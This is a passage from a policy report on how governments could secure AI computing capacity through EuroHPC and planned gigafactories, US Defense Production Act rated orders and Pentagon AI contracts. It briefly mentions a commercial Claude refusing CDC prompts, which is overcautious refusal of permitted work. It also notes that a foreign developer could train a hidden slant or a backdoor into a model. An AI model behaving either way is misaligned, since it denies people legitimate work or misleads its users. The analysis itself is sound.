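The simplest way to adapt AIRR would be to add a small share for government analysis and let the Cabinet Office allocate it. A share of 72 chips for a full year would provide about 631,000 GPU hours, much less than the 1 million that a single start-up can receive.

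Scientists would lose computing time, about 8% of the total if the hours came out of a competition like the June 2026 call. The government would also have to change the grant terms, probably with the Treasury's agreement, because the Treasury provided the money for research and development. Ministers could reasonably decide this was worth doing, but they should then publish the size of the share and the rules for increasing it, which they have not done for AISI.

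## EU AI factories, gigafactories and purchased access time

In the European Union, many governments share public supercomputers, so a guaranteed share like the one Britain gives AISI would have to work across borders. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys the machines. Its members are the Union, the member states, several other countries and industry associations. EuroHPC now also plans to buy time in much larger private data centres, called AI gigafactories, and expects public administrations to use some of that time.

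### How governments share the supercomputers

The Council of the European Union set the basic rules for EuroHPC's supercomputers in *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021). EuroHPC owns the high-end machines, and a computing centre in the host country runs each one. The Union pays up to half the cost of buying and running such a machine and gets computing time in proportion. The host country gets the remaining time or splits it with other countries that helped to pay. For mid-range machines, which EuroHPC owns jointly with the host, the Union's share is at most 35%.

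The most powerful machine is JUPITER in Germany. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts its capacity at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. If the Union holds the maximum share of one half, it has the equivalent of about 12,000 H100 chips, more than twice the number of chips in Isambard-AI.

An AI factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with a large data centre and services for developing and testing models, according to the Council of the European Union's *Boosting AI with supercomputers*. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 of them in 16 member states, and 13 linked sites called antennas, including one in the United Kingdom.

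Some factories still don't have their new machines. According to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, EuroHPC published its choice of supplier for one AI supercomputer, LUMI-AI, in August 2026, and its approval of a call for tenders for another, PIAST, only in November.

Most users have to compete for computing time. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Access Calls Webinar* (2026) describes the calls as highly competitive and requiring scientific excellence. EuroHPC JU slides from November 2024 show 12-month allocations, with application dates every two months for one type of call and twice a year for another. The AI factories also offer free support, but aim it at start-ups and smaller companies.

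### Can officials use them for administration?

European law allows officials to use public supercomputers for more purposes than the British rules, which limit public bodies to research and development. The 2021 regulation lists "public sector applications" alongside publicly funded research among the main uses of EuroHPC's machines. In its preamble, ministers called supercomputing a strategic resource for policymaking and gave the example of simulating ways out of pandemic restrictions. Testing a rent cap under different economic conditions would be a similar use.

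The procedures suit researchers better. Public bodies pay nothing for time from the Union's share, but they generally have to go through an open call and peer review. Users other than small companies must also follow open-science rules for sharing what they learn. As with NAIRR and AIRR, these terms would not suit confidential advice needed within days.

The host country's time may be easier to get. The rules on open calls and peer review cover the Union's share, so a host government can presumably choose its own procedure for the rest. A German ministry could then ask its own government for time on JUPITER, but a ministry in a country that had not helped to pay for any machine would not have this option.

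EuroHPC can also grant computing time without a competition to projects that are strategic for the Union. The main example is Destination Earth, which is building a digital replica of the planet to explore natural processes and human activities. *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) gave the project 5% of EuroHPC's time on five supercomputers until the end of 2026. On JUPITER, that would be about 600 chips if the Union's share is half the machine. EuroHPC's governing board has since approved access for 2027 and 2028.

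Under the 2024 decision, another 5% was available for strategic projects, and Destination Earth could use it until someone else qualified. If that is still true, a shared service for government analysis could apply for it. Destination Earth's request arrived on 1 October 2024, and the board approved it on 27 November after checks by the executive director and the European Commission. Eight weeks is too slow in a crisis but acceptable for setting up a permanent service. Applicants would have to show that the service mattered to the whole Union, so analysing one country's rent policy would probably not be enough.

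### Direct access in an emergency

EuroHPC has a firmer emergency rule than AIRR or NAIRR. Under Article 17(9) of the 2021 regulation, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access to the supercomputers when the Union requests it for crisis management, crucial emergency services such as those for health or climate, or anything the Union considers essential to its security and defence. The machines otherwise focus on civilian work.

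Only the Union can make the request, which in practice probably means the Commission, so a member state would have to persuade it to act. The regulation does not require anyone to declare a disaster first, and it leaves much of the judgment to the Union, which would help with policy analysis. Advice on closing borders in a pandemic could well count as crisis management, but advice on an ordinary decision about rents would not.

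The regulation leaves the practical conditions to EuroHPC's Governing Board. It does not specify how quickly access must start, how many chips the access covers or whose jobs stop. The rule appears among those on the Union's share of computing time, so it probably does not apply to the host country's share.

It is unclear whether the Union has ever used this power. Destination Earth gained access under the rule for strategic projects, so its experience does not show that the emergency rule works. Even after a quick approval, officials could face the permission delays that participants in the 2024 American exercise expected.

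### The plan for gigafactories

AI factories are small by the standards of the leading AI companies. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) therefore allows EuroHPC to support gigafactories, each with at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories. The regulation took effect on 20 January 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). While ministers were still negotiating, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) estimated that each site would cost €3–5 billion and argued that sums this large called for a more market-driven approach.

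Groups of companies will build and run the gigafactories, and public bodies will be major customers. EuroHPC JU opened the competition on 30 July (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). It wants up to seven sites, in two sizes.

| | Medium-scale sites | Large-scale sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at first (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
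| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payments per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU payments per site, if funded | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

Each newer chip counts as more than one H100, so the sites will contain fewer physical chips than the numbers in the table. If all seven reached their full minimum size, they would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

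Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states have joined the purchase. It puts public funding at up to €10 billion and expected private investment at €20 billion or more. Most of the public money is uncertain. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states must at least match. The other €4 billion from the EU depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

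EuroHPC had not announced any winners or sites by early December 2026. In November it gave bidders for the medium-scale sites until February because some governments had not finished approving their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* names the German technology companies Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits among the contenders.

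Before the extension, european.cloud (2026) expected decisions in early 2027. Winners have up to 18 months after signing the contract to open. A large gigafactory that signs in spring 2027 might therefore not open until autumn 2028, and medium-scale ones could take longer.

### What a guaranteed purchase buys

The 2026 regulation allowed EuroHPC JU either to contribute to the cost of the computing equipment and own the corresponding part, or to promise in advance to buy computing time. In answers published before the call, EuroHPC JU expected bidders to choose between the two, but the final call uses only the promise to buy computing time.

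EuroHPC starts paying once a gigafactory has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, and continues for five years, so it does not pay for a site that never opens. The operator can show EuroHPC's promise to pay to banks and investors when it raises money. But if the operator goes bankrupt, EuroHPC will have only a contract with the failed company, because it does not own the gigafactory's machines.

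The EU's payment cannot exceed 17% of what the computing equipment costs, and one or more participating countries must at least match it. It would be easy to read this as a right to 17% of the machine. Suppose a large gigafactory opens with 40,000 H100-equivalents and spends €1.2 billion on equipment. Seventeen per cent of that is €204 million, so the EU can pay its full first-phase amount of €200 million. Over five years, the chips could supply at most:

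40,000 × 24 × 365 × 5 ≈ 1.75 billion GPU hours

If the operator charged only for the equipment, an hour would cost about €0.68 and the EU would get a sixth of the machine. But the operator also has to pay for the building, electricity and staff, and it wants to make a profit. Raising the price per hour to cover these would reduce the EU's share.

| Price per GPU hour | GPU hours for €200 million | Chips running constantly for five years | Share of the machine |
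|---|---|---|---|
| €0.68 (equipment only) | 292 million | 6,667 | 16.7% |
| €2 | 100 million | 2,283 | 5.7% |
| €5 | 40 million | 913 | 2.3% |

These prices are illustrative, because bidders will set the real ones. The highest is close to what SpaceX was asking for older chips. EuroHPC expects large discounts for its long commitment, so a price nearer €2 seems more likely. If the host country paid the same amount at the same price, it would get the same number of hours.

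The timing of the payments also raises the price. The operator has to buy its chips before it opens, but the EU pays over the following five years. If the operator's cost of capital is 8%, five year-end payments of €40 million are worth only about €160 million to it on opening day. It would probably charge more per hour to make up the difference.

The Council explained in 2025 that it defined the limit by value to account for the operating costs of the EU's use and to avoid an extra burden on the companies. The final regulation makes each government's access time proportional to its purchase, but does not fix how much of the machine a given payment buys.

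The purchase includes software and support as well as chips. Ready-to-use services, such as models the operator has already installed, will get half of the first contract's computing time at medium-scale sites and 40% at large-scale sites. EuroHPC considers these services particularly relevant to public administrations, because using them doesn't require in-house AI developers. The housing ministry could send its documents and questions to a model already running.

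### Control of a gigafactory

The operator would control the chips from day to day. EuroHPC requires a European-controlled company to lead each project, and staff must run the core systems from within the EU. A public governance body of the Commission and the countries that pay must approve any change of ownership or removal of critical equipment from the EU, but it would not manage the daily queue of jobs.

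American companies could still have a large role. Cloud providers from outside Europe can take part in the projects or rent capacity, and the services they sell to their own customers may be exempt from many of the sovereignty rules. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) urged EuroHPC to exclude any bidding group that such providers dominate. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will also remain American. The US government could therefore delay new deliveries, though chips already installed would presumably keep working.

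The operator can offer open or commercial models. An order like the June 2026 US directive could cut off an American commercial model, so governments would be wise to have an open-weight model installed as well. The 2026 regulation also allows EuroHPC to give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models, and public authorities could then use those models.

A running service could start on the housing ministry's questions within minutes, but a sudden need for thousands of chips would be harder to meet. The emergency right in Article 17(9) covers EuroHPC's own supercomputers. The 2026 regulation creates no equivalent for gigafactories, although the Governing Board can write special access rules for strategic and security projects. For exceptionally heavy jobs, operators need only make their best efforts to provide the chips as a priority, on terms agreed with the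 public buyers.

At €2 an hour, the EU would have 20 million GPU hours a year at the gigafactory in the example. That is enough to run 2,283 chips all year, or all 40,000 for about three weeks. Buying the hours does not give the EU a right to use them all at once. A government that wanted a compute reserve would need a contract stating how many chips it could claim, how soon and for how long.

Officials would have a clear right to use the EU's access time, and public bodies would not pay for it. But the 2026 regulation reserves capacity for EU-funded research projects and gives them scheduling priority, so a ministry might have to wait behind them. Operators do not have to support classified information, which would rule out some security work.

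### When many governments need it at once

A shared reserve works best when its members need it at different times. If one country has a flood in March and another has an energy shortage in October, both can use the same chips. But in a pandemic or a run on European banks, most governments would request access in the same week.

The total capacity might be enough. At €2 an hour, the EU's firm commitment of €1 billion would buy 100 million GPU hours a year across the seven gigafactories, or about 11,400 chips running constantly. The ministry in the earlier example needed 72 chips for a week, so 11,400 could supply nearly six ministries in each of the 27 member states. In practice, researchers and companies would already be using much of this capacity, so someone would have to decide whose work should stop.

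Governments would probably also disagree about who should go first. The EuroHPC regulations set no order of priority between countries in an emergency. Equal shares would give Malta as much as Germany, while shares based on payment would favour governments that could afford to buy more. Allocating time by need would be fairer in principle, but every government would have a reason to exaggerate its need.

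The Governing Board could settle part of this in advance by guaranteeing each member state 72 chips during a Europe-wide crisis. The guarantee would take 1,944 chips, about a sixth of the EU's capacity in this example, and the Commission could distribute the rest as the crisis developed. Small countries could then rely on a minimum, and large ones could still receive more if they were badly affected.

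Governments could avoid some of the argument over access by using computing time they have bought. EuroHPC lets each country decide how to manage and use its own share, and participating countries without a gigafactory can also buy time in one. A government could reserve part of its purchase for ministries without asking the other 26 member states. It could also keep its questions confidential, which would be difficult if it had to justify them to the Commission or a board of other governments.

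The EU's share would be better suited to work that many countries need. In a pandemic, for example, most governments would want a review of the evidence on school closures, and EuroHPC could provide the chips to run it once for all of them. Each government could then use its own computing time to compare options for its schools.

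## Legal powers to claim commercial computing capacity

Under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, the US government can order a company to serve it before its other customers. In a crisis, it could therefore claim computing capacity that it had never bought. Officials could probably use the Act to get priority access to an AI model that a company already sells, provided their work counted as "national defense", but most policy analysis would not. The Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

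### Priority orders and allocation

The Defense Production Act gives the president two relevant powers. The priority power lets him require a company to fill contracts that promote national defense, known as rated orders, before any others. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains that for an AI model, this would mean the government gets the same product as other customers, only sooner. He considers this power well established. Agencies regularly use it for defense purchases, including software and IT services.

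The president can also force a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. In theory, he could tell a cloud company how to divide its chips among its users. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Otherwise the allocation power has hardly been used since the 1950s, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites.

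Some officials think the Act applies to the chip industry. An administration official said the Act could force Nvidia to shift production, according to a November 2026 Washington Post report cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*.

Before the government can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship. He could easily have made that case for AI chips in mid-2026, but it would have been harder once companies began reporting unsold servers.

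### A rated order from issue to delivery

Suppose a hurricane destroys thousands of homes on a Sunday, and HUD has until Friday to advise on where to house the families. HUD wants to use a few dozen AI agents to compare the options, but so many people are using the AI developer's service that requests are timing out.

HUD could not rate the order on its own, because a 2012 executive order requires the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security to first determine that the programme is necessary or appropriate for national defense. Homeland Security covers civilian emergencies, so HUD would probably ask that department for the determination, and FEMA, which is part of the department, could place the order.

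The Commerce Department's regulations require a rated order to include a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier must comply. An order rated "DO" goes ahead of all ordinary orders, and one rated "DX", which the government keeps for its most urgent programmes, goes ahead of DO orders too. FEMA would be wise to specify an amount, such as a number of tokens per second until Friday, because a promise of "priority" would be hard to check.

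The developer normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, so HUD's deadline could pass before the developer had to reply. But for emergency preparedness, the government can require an answer as soon as six hours after the order arrives if the disaster has already happened.

Once a developer accepts a rated order, it must rearrange its work as far as necessary to meet the delivery date. It also passes the rating on to its own suppliers. If it needed more chips from Amazon, for example, it would send Amazon a rated order, which Amazon would have to put ahead of its ordinary customers' orders. This matters because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware.

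If HUD already had an account, the developer might only need to raise a usage limit to fill the order, which could take minutes. A new account could take much longer, because HUD must still follow the government's security and privacy rules when it places a rated order. The time-consuming work is therefore much the same as for a public supercomputer, and HUD could do most of it before hurricane season.

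A person who wilfully disobeys a rated order faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is small for a large AI company, but its executives would presumably take the prison term seriously.

### When a developer can refuse

Under 15 C.F.R. § 700.13, a developer must reject an order if it cannot deliver by the requested date, but it must then offer the earliest date it can meet. A developer can justify the delay by earlier rated orders of equal or higher rank, but not by commitments to ordinary customers. During a war, HUD might therefore have to wait behind the Pentagon.

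Other grounds for refusing an order are optional, and the Commerce Department can overrule them. Rozenshtein quotes two of these, which let a company refuse a buyer who is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment" or an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". The second ground would probably protect the weights of a closed model, because most developers do not sell copies. Anthropic might find this harder to argue against the Pentagon, because the company has already delivered models for the military to run.

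A company may also refuse to supply something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer could therefore withhold a model it uses only internally, which might be its best. It could perhaps also refuse to hand over its research chips if it had never rented any out.

But HUD would be ordering answers from a model that was already on sale. The developer's own research is not a customer's order, so the developer probably could not delay HUD's work to keep that research running. No court appears to have tested the priority power on AI, but in principle it is a fairly good remedy for the main worry behind a compute reserve, that developers will put their own research before their government customers.

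### Changed terms and retrained models

Rozenshtein wrote two days before the Pentagon's February 2026 deadline for Anthropic. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act, so courts did not have to decide how far it goes. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the government might have made.

The government could have demanded the same model without Anthropic's contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It would argue that the product, including its weights and abilities, stays the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic would reply that its limits are part of the service and that it sells nobody a version without them. The regulation helps Anthropic, since a supplier can normally insist on its established terms. But the allocation power lets the president set conditions, and Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favours the government. Charlie Bullock,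 another lawyer he cites, thinks neither side is certain to win.

The government could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restraints. This looks much more like ordering a new product. Some agencies believe the Act allows it, but Baker finds nothing in the text that clearly does, and the Supreme Court has become sceptical of agencies that claim large powers from vague laws. In the government's favour, the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

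Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge refused one of those requests because Congress had not granted the power. The government would be in a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which does authorise compulsion. A developer could still argue that training a model is a form of expression, so forcing it to retrain the model would violate its right to free speech, but that question is unsettled.

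Civilian departments would mostly want an existing product on its normal terms, which is the easiest case. The commercial version of Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but even that agency could have ordered the government version that Anthropic already offered.

According to Rozenshtein, a company that objected to an order would probably comply under protest and ask a court to block it. A judge can sometimes grant a temporary block within days, so the government might lose access to the model before a department could finish an urgent analysis.

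The government may not need to issue an order, because a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behaviour. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported in October 2026 that Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, was prepared to use a range of executive powers against uncooperative developers. Such pressure could get a department access quickly, but it would not give the department a right to access that officials could rely on when planning.

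### Does policy analysis count as national defense?

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes the Defense Production Act's current definition of "national defense". The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and aid to foreign militaries. It also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

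These powers fit analysis of how to house people after a hurricane fairly well, but not analysis of whether to cap rents in an ordinary year. Cases such as a run on the banks fall in between, because officials could argue that the financial system is critical infrastructure. The 2012 executive order also mentions continuity of government, which might cover analysis for the president and cabinet after an attack on Washington.

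H.R. 7688, a bill to extend and revise the Act, would add public health emergencies to the definition. But it would also allow the government to use its Title I powers, which include rated orders, only in response to a national emergency, a disaster declared under the Stafford Act or a public health emergency.

| Question for the AI agents | Under the current Act | If H.R. 7688 became law |
|---|---|---|
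| Where to house hurricane victims | Probably covered | Covered once the president declares a disaster |
| Which power stations to restart first after a cyberattack | Probably covered | Covered only after a declaration |
| Whether to close schools in a pandemic | Arguable | Probably covered once the health secretary declares an emergency |
| Whether to cap rents | Almost certainly not covered | Almost certainly not covered |

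Having to declare a national emergency may not restrain a president much. Dozens are in force at any time, and presidents have declared them over matters as ordinary as energy supply.

Presidents have also interpreted national defense broadly. *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (Farber, 2026) uses renewable energy to show how broadly the term can apply. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that Trump invoked the Act in October 2026 to spend $150 million on increasing petrol and diesel production and lowering prices. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) criticises administrations of both parties for using an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise favoured industries.

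These examples are weaker precedents for a rent-cap order than they seem, because most involve a different part of the Act, under which the government offers companies loans, purchases and subsidies. Companies that receive money have little reason to sue, but a developer forced to put a study of rents ahead of its paying customers would have good reason to. A president who issued such an order would also give later presidents a way to commandeer AI services for almost any purpose.

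### Whether the Act is in force

The Act was in force in early December 2026, but most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, and recent renewals have been short.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The powers expired |
| 12 November 2025 | A stopgap funding law revived them |
| December 2025 | The annual defence law extended them to 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Another stopgap law extended them to 11 December 2026 |

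The Congressional Research Service (2025) lists the November 2025 extension as part of the stopgap law, and Manufacturing Dive reported the one in the defence law. The text of the latest extension, in the Congressional Record (2026), changes only the date. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that it passed the House by 370 votes to 48, so the extension's short length does not seem to reflect much opposition to the Act. Congress tied it to a temporary budget, and Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Congress still had not settled spending for the 2027 financial year by 23 November.

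Congress will probably renew the powers again, although they could lapse first. By August 2026 it had reauthorised parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every 17 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the past 40 years the powers have lapsed at least twice, for ten months from October 1990 and for six weeks in 2025.

If the Act lapses, the government cannot issue new rated orders under it. Existing orders should continue, because the section that sets the expiry date also protects contracts and obligations made before that date. If FEMA had ordered three months of model access on 10 December, the developer would probably still have to provide it after the 11th, though it might dispute whether the contract had kept its priority.

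The armed forces can use other laws if the Act lapses. In January 1991, with the Act lapsed and the Gulf War about to begin, President George H. W. Bush delegated powers under older statutes so that the military could keep placing priority orders. Those statutes would be of little use to HUD. A lapse would therefore hurt civilian departments most, and they already have the weakest claim on AI services.

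H.R. 7688 would extend the powers to September 2031. Agencies that hold them would have to send the officials who oversee the Act an annual strategy and the results of a tabletop exercise, which could include a shortage of computing capacity. A new subcommittee would study how the government and industry could use AI and other emerging technologies for national defense. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. In June, Davidson (2026) proposed adding it to the annual defense bill through *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. H.R. 7688 had not become law by early December.

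### Agreeing on priority in advance

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, proposed a more orderly approach, in which the Defense Department would seek agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure for priority access in a national emergency. The agreements were meant to prepare the department for a major conflict.

No signed agreement of this kind appears to be public. The Pentagon's deal with Anthropic came shortly before the plan and gave it access to models for ordinary use. The department may have added emergency terms to other contracts without announcing them, since it has good reasons not to tell adversaries how much capacity it could call on.

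Such an agreement would have advantages over a rated order. It could fix the number of chips, the price and the notice period, and both sides could test it. As an ordinary contract, it would also remain in force if the Act lapsed. The government could then keep rated orders for unforeseen needs or for a provider that broke its promise.

The agreement could also reduce the harm to other customers. Large cloud companies already sell some capacity at a discount on condition that they can take it back, and Amazon gives these customers two minutes' notice. If the government's emergency share came from this pool, the customers who lost machines would already have accepted that risk for a lower price. But the pool tends to shrink when demand is high, so the agreement would need to guarantee a minimum size.

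The plan's proposal covers only the Defense Department. GSA, which buys for civilian agencies, could negotiate a similar clause. It would not have to show that rent policy counts as national defense, because the provider would have agreed to the terms. Such a paid clause would be easier to enforce than the voluntary commitments in the plan for a National Strategic Computing Reserve.

### Powers in Britain and the European Union

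Britain's nearest equivalent is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations, including regulations to requisition property. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, and the regulations lapse after 30 days. Ministers could perhaps use them to take over a data centre during a national catastrophe, but they could hardly use them for routine policy analysis, such as advice on rents.

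The European Chips Act allows the Commission to make certain chipmakers prioritise critical orders during a declared semiconductor crisis. This could help a hospital equipment maker that had run out of components, but not a ministry that needed AI analysis within days, because the power covers chip factories and not data centres.

Neither law gives a government control over a model whose developer and weights are in the United States. An American rated order could even make matters worse for allies. A British ministry that rented computing from an American cloud company, for example, might be one of the customers whose service the company delayed to fill the order.

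### Claiming capacity or owning it

A legal claim costs nothing until the government uses it. The housing ministry needed 72 chips for five days, or 8,640 GPU hours. At $12 per GPU hour, the upper end of SpaceX's reduced price for small Blackwell clusters, that would cost about $104,000. Renting the same chips for a year would cost about $7.6 million. Companies are not allowed to charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one, so the government would also avoid paying crisis prices.

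The yearly rental would still be better value for a department that used the chips most weeks. It would also let staff practise, which an unused claim would not. Officials who had never run AI agents on their own data would be unlikely to get a useful answer from the agents in the first week of a crisis.

Claiming commercial capacity is faster than building a data centre but slower than using machines the government already controls. To use a rated order, a department has to obtain a determination, wait for the developer's reply and possibly deal with a lawsuit. An agreement signed in advance could remove most of this delay.

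The biggest difference between claiming commercial capacity and using government-owned machines is that the government depends more on the developer. A rated order can put a department ahead of other customers, but the developer's engineers still have to keep the model running, fix errors and help with unfamiliar tasks. A reluctant company could do only what the order required. However, the department would get the latest model, which it might not be able to install on its own machines at any price.

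Claims by policy offices alone would displace little other work. Fifty departments with 72 chips each would need 3,600 chips, well under 1% of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. A military emergency could take far more. The Act largely lets the supplier decide whose work to delay. The supplier might slow service for free users or smaller customers, or slow its own research. Customers whose service was delayed would have little recourse, because the Act protects companies from damages when they break other contracts to comply with an order.

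This protection can extend to delays caused by informal government pressure. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines after the government pressed manufacturers to put military work first. Eastern won a verdict of about $25 million, but a federal appeals court overturned it in 1976 and accepted that such pressure could excuse a delay. A hospital that lost its AI service because of a rated order might therefore get no compensation from the developer. The government could compensate such customers itself, which would be fairer and would discourage it from claiming capacity unnecessarily.

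### When the data centre fails

A rated order is of no immediate use if the data centre has no power. Large sites have backup generators, but their fuel may last only a day or two without new deliveries. Under a Texas law passed in 2025, large new data centres must be able to cut their use of grid power when the state runs short of electricity. In a severe winter storm, the government might claim computing capacity at a data centre while the grid operator was cutting the site's grid power.

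Faults can also spread within a single cloud company. On 20 October 2025 a failure in Amazon's Virginia region disrupted online services around the world, including some at Britain's tax authority, for much of a day. A developer that rents from several clouds could move a government's work elsewhere, but other customers would be trying to move at the same time.

A government can lose access even to computers it owns. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down more than 600 government systems and destroyed a shared drive where civil servants kept their work files. The drive had no outside backup. A single public supercomputer would be just as vulnerable, whereas cloud companies have other sites.

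The Act could help with repairs, since its definition of national defense includes restoring critical infrastructure. The government could use rated orders to get generators, transformers or replacement chips delivered sooner. But large transformers can take years to make, so even a prioritized order might take months. A department with analysis due within days would need a second site that already had its files and a working model, far enough away that the same storm or power cut was unlikely to affect both.

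## Which models a government could run, and how much analysis they would yield

A backup site with power and chips still needs a model. A government could download an open-weight model, persuade a developer to install a closed one on government networks, or pay for a national model. Open-weight models give it the most control. Closed models are usually better but come with conditions. The British government's support for one national model has so far amounted to about four days of computing time on a single supercomputer.

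### Open weights and the distance to the frontier

Once a ministry has a copy of an open-weight model, the developer cannot withdraw it or see what officials ask it. The ministry's engineers can decide when to install a newer release, retrain the model on housing data, and test it as much as they like. But they cannot reliably work out from its trillion weights why the model recommended a subsidy over a rent cap, and most developers do not publish their training data.

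The best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on its index of general ability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports larger gaps in later measurements of particular skills. In September open models trailed by about seven months on a test of furniture assembly. In October the leading open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

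The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* concludes from a comparison with private tests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. That is a long time in AI, where the best score on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

Open models can nevertheless do serious work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2.6, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have driven Anthropic's growth. Researchers at Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to turn unreleased security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

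Nobody appears to have measured the gap on policy advice. A model six months behind would probably be adequate for comparing rent policies, where much of the work is reading evaluations and checking sums. It would be a bigger handicap for a team defending hospitals against an attacker using the newest model.

### Relying on Chinese developers

Kimi and GLM are Chinese models. If a ministry runs them on its own machines with no internet connection, they cannot send its files to China. However, a developer could in principle train a model to slant its answers on certain subjects, or to write insecure code under rare conditions that testers might never come across. The danger depends on the question. A Chinese developer has little to gain from distorting advice on rent caps, but officials should be much more careful with advice on Taiwan or telecoms equipment.

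The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to assess the risks of Chinese models and restrict them where justified. Its paper *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) also recommends supporting American open-weight models, so that China doesn't dominate a market with considerable demand. It warns that anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards from open weights. A health ministry might want to remove them if a model refused to discuss a dangerous virus, but it would then have to prevent misuse without the developer's help.

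Chinese developers could also stop publishing their best weights. The ministry's existing copies would still work, but it would have nothing to replace them with as they became outdated. It could keep a second open-weight model from a developer such as France's Mistral and test both on the same past decisions. Having the second model would also help if the United States pressed its allies to give up Chinese models.

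### The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies

In May 2026 the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies would deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", a standard close to the one Anthropic had rejected. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, the agreements cover Impact Level 6, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for more restricted data.

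The department did not disclose who would hold the weights, who could change the models or what would happen when an agreement ended. Some suppliers had revealed more about their deals with the department earlier in the year.

OpenAI provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company runs and updates its own safeguards, including classifiers, programs that check how people use the model. Its security-cleared staff stay involved, and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. The Pentagon therefore probably has no copy it could run without OpenAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a February amendment, obtained through a lawsuit, that lets OpenAI place engineers in military commands. The government blacked out the whole section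 on "System Oversight", so outsiders cannot check how much control the company has.

Google described its classified deal as API access to its commercial models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers without the customer needing the weights. Google must adjust its safety settings at the government's request and cannot veto the government's lawful decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. The Pentagon has more say over Gemini's behaviour than over ChatGPT's, but it could probably lose either model if the supplier left.

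Anthropic had less control over its older deployment. Anthropic executive Thiyagu Ramasamy told a court that the company could update Claude on military systems only if both the government and the cloud provider approved, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). The Pentagon can also test each model before deploying it, according to a later filing reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

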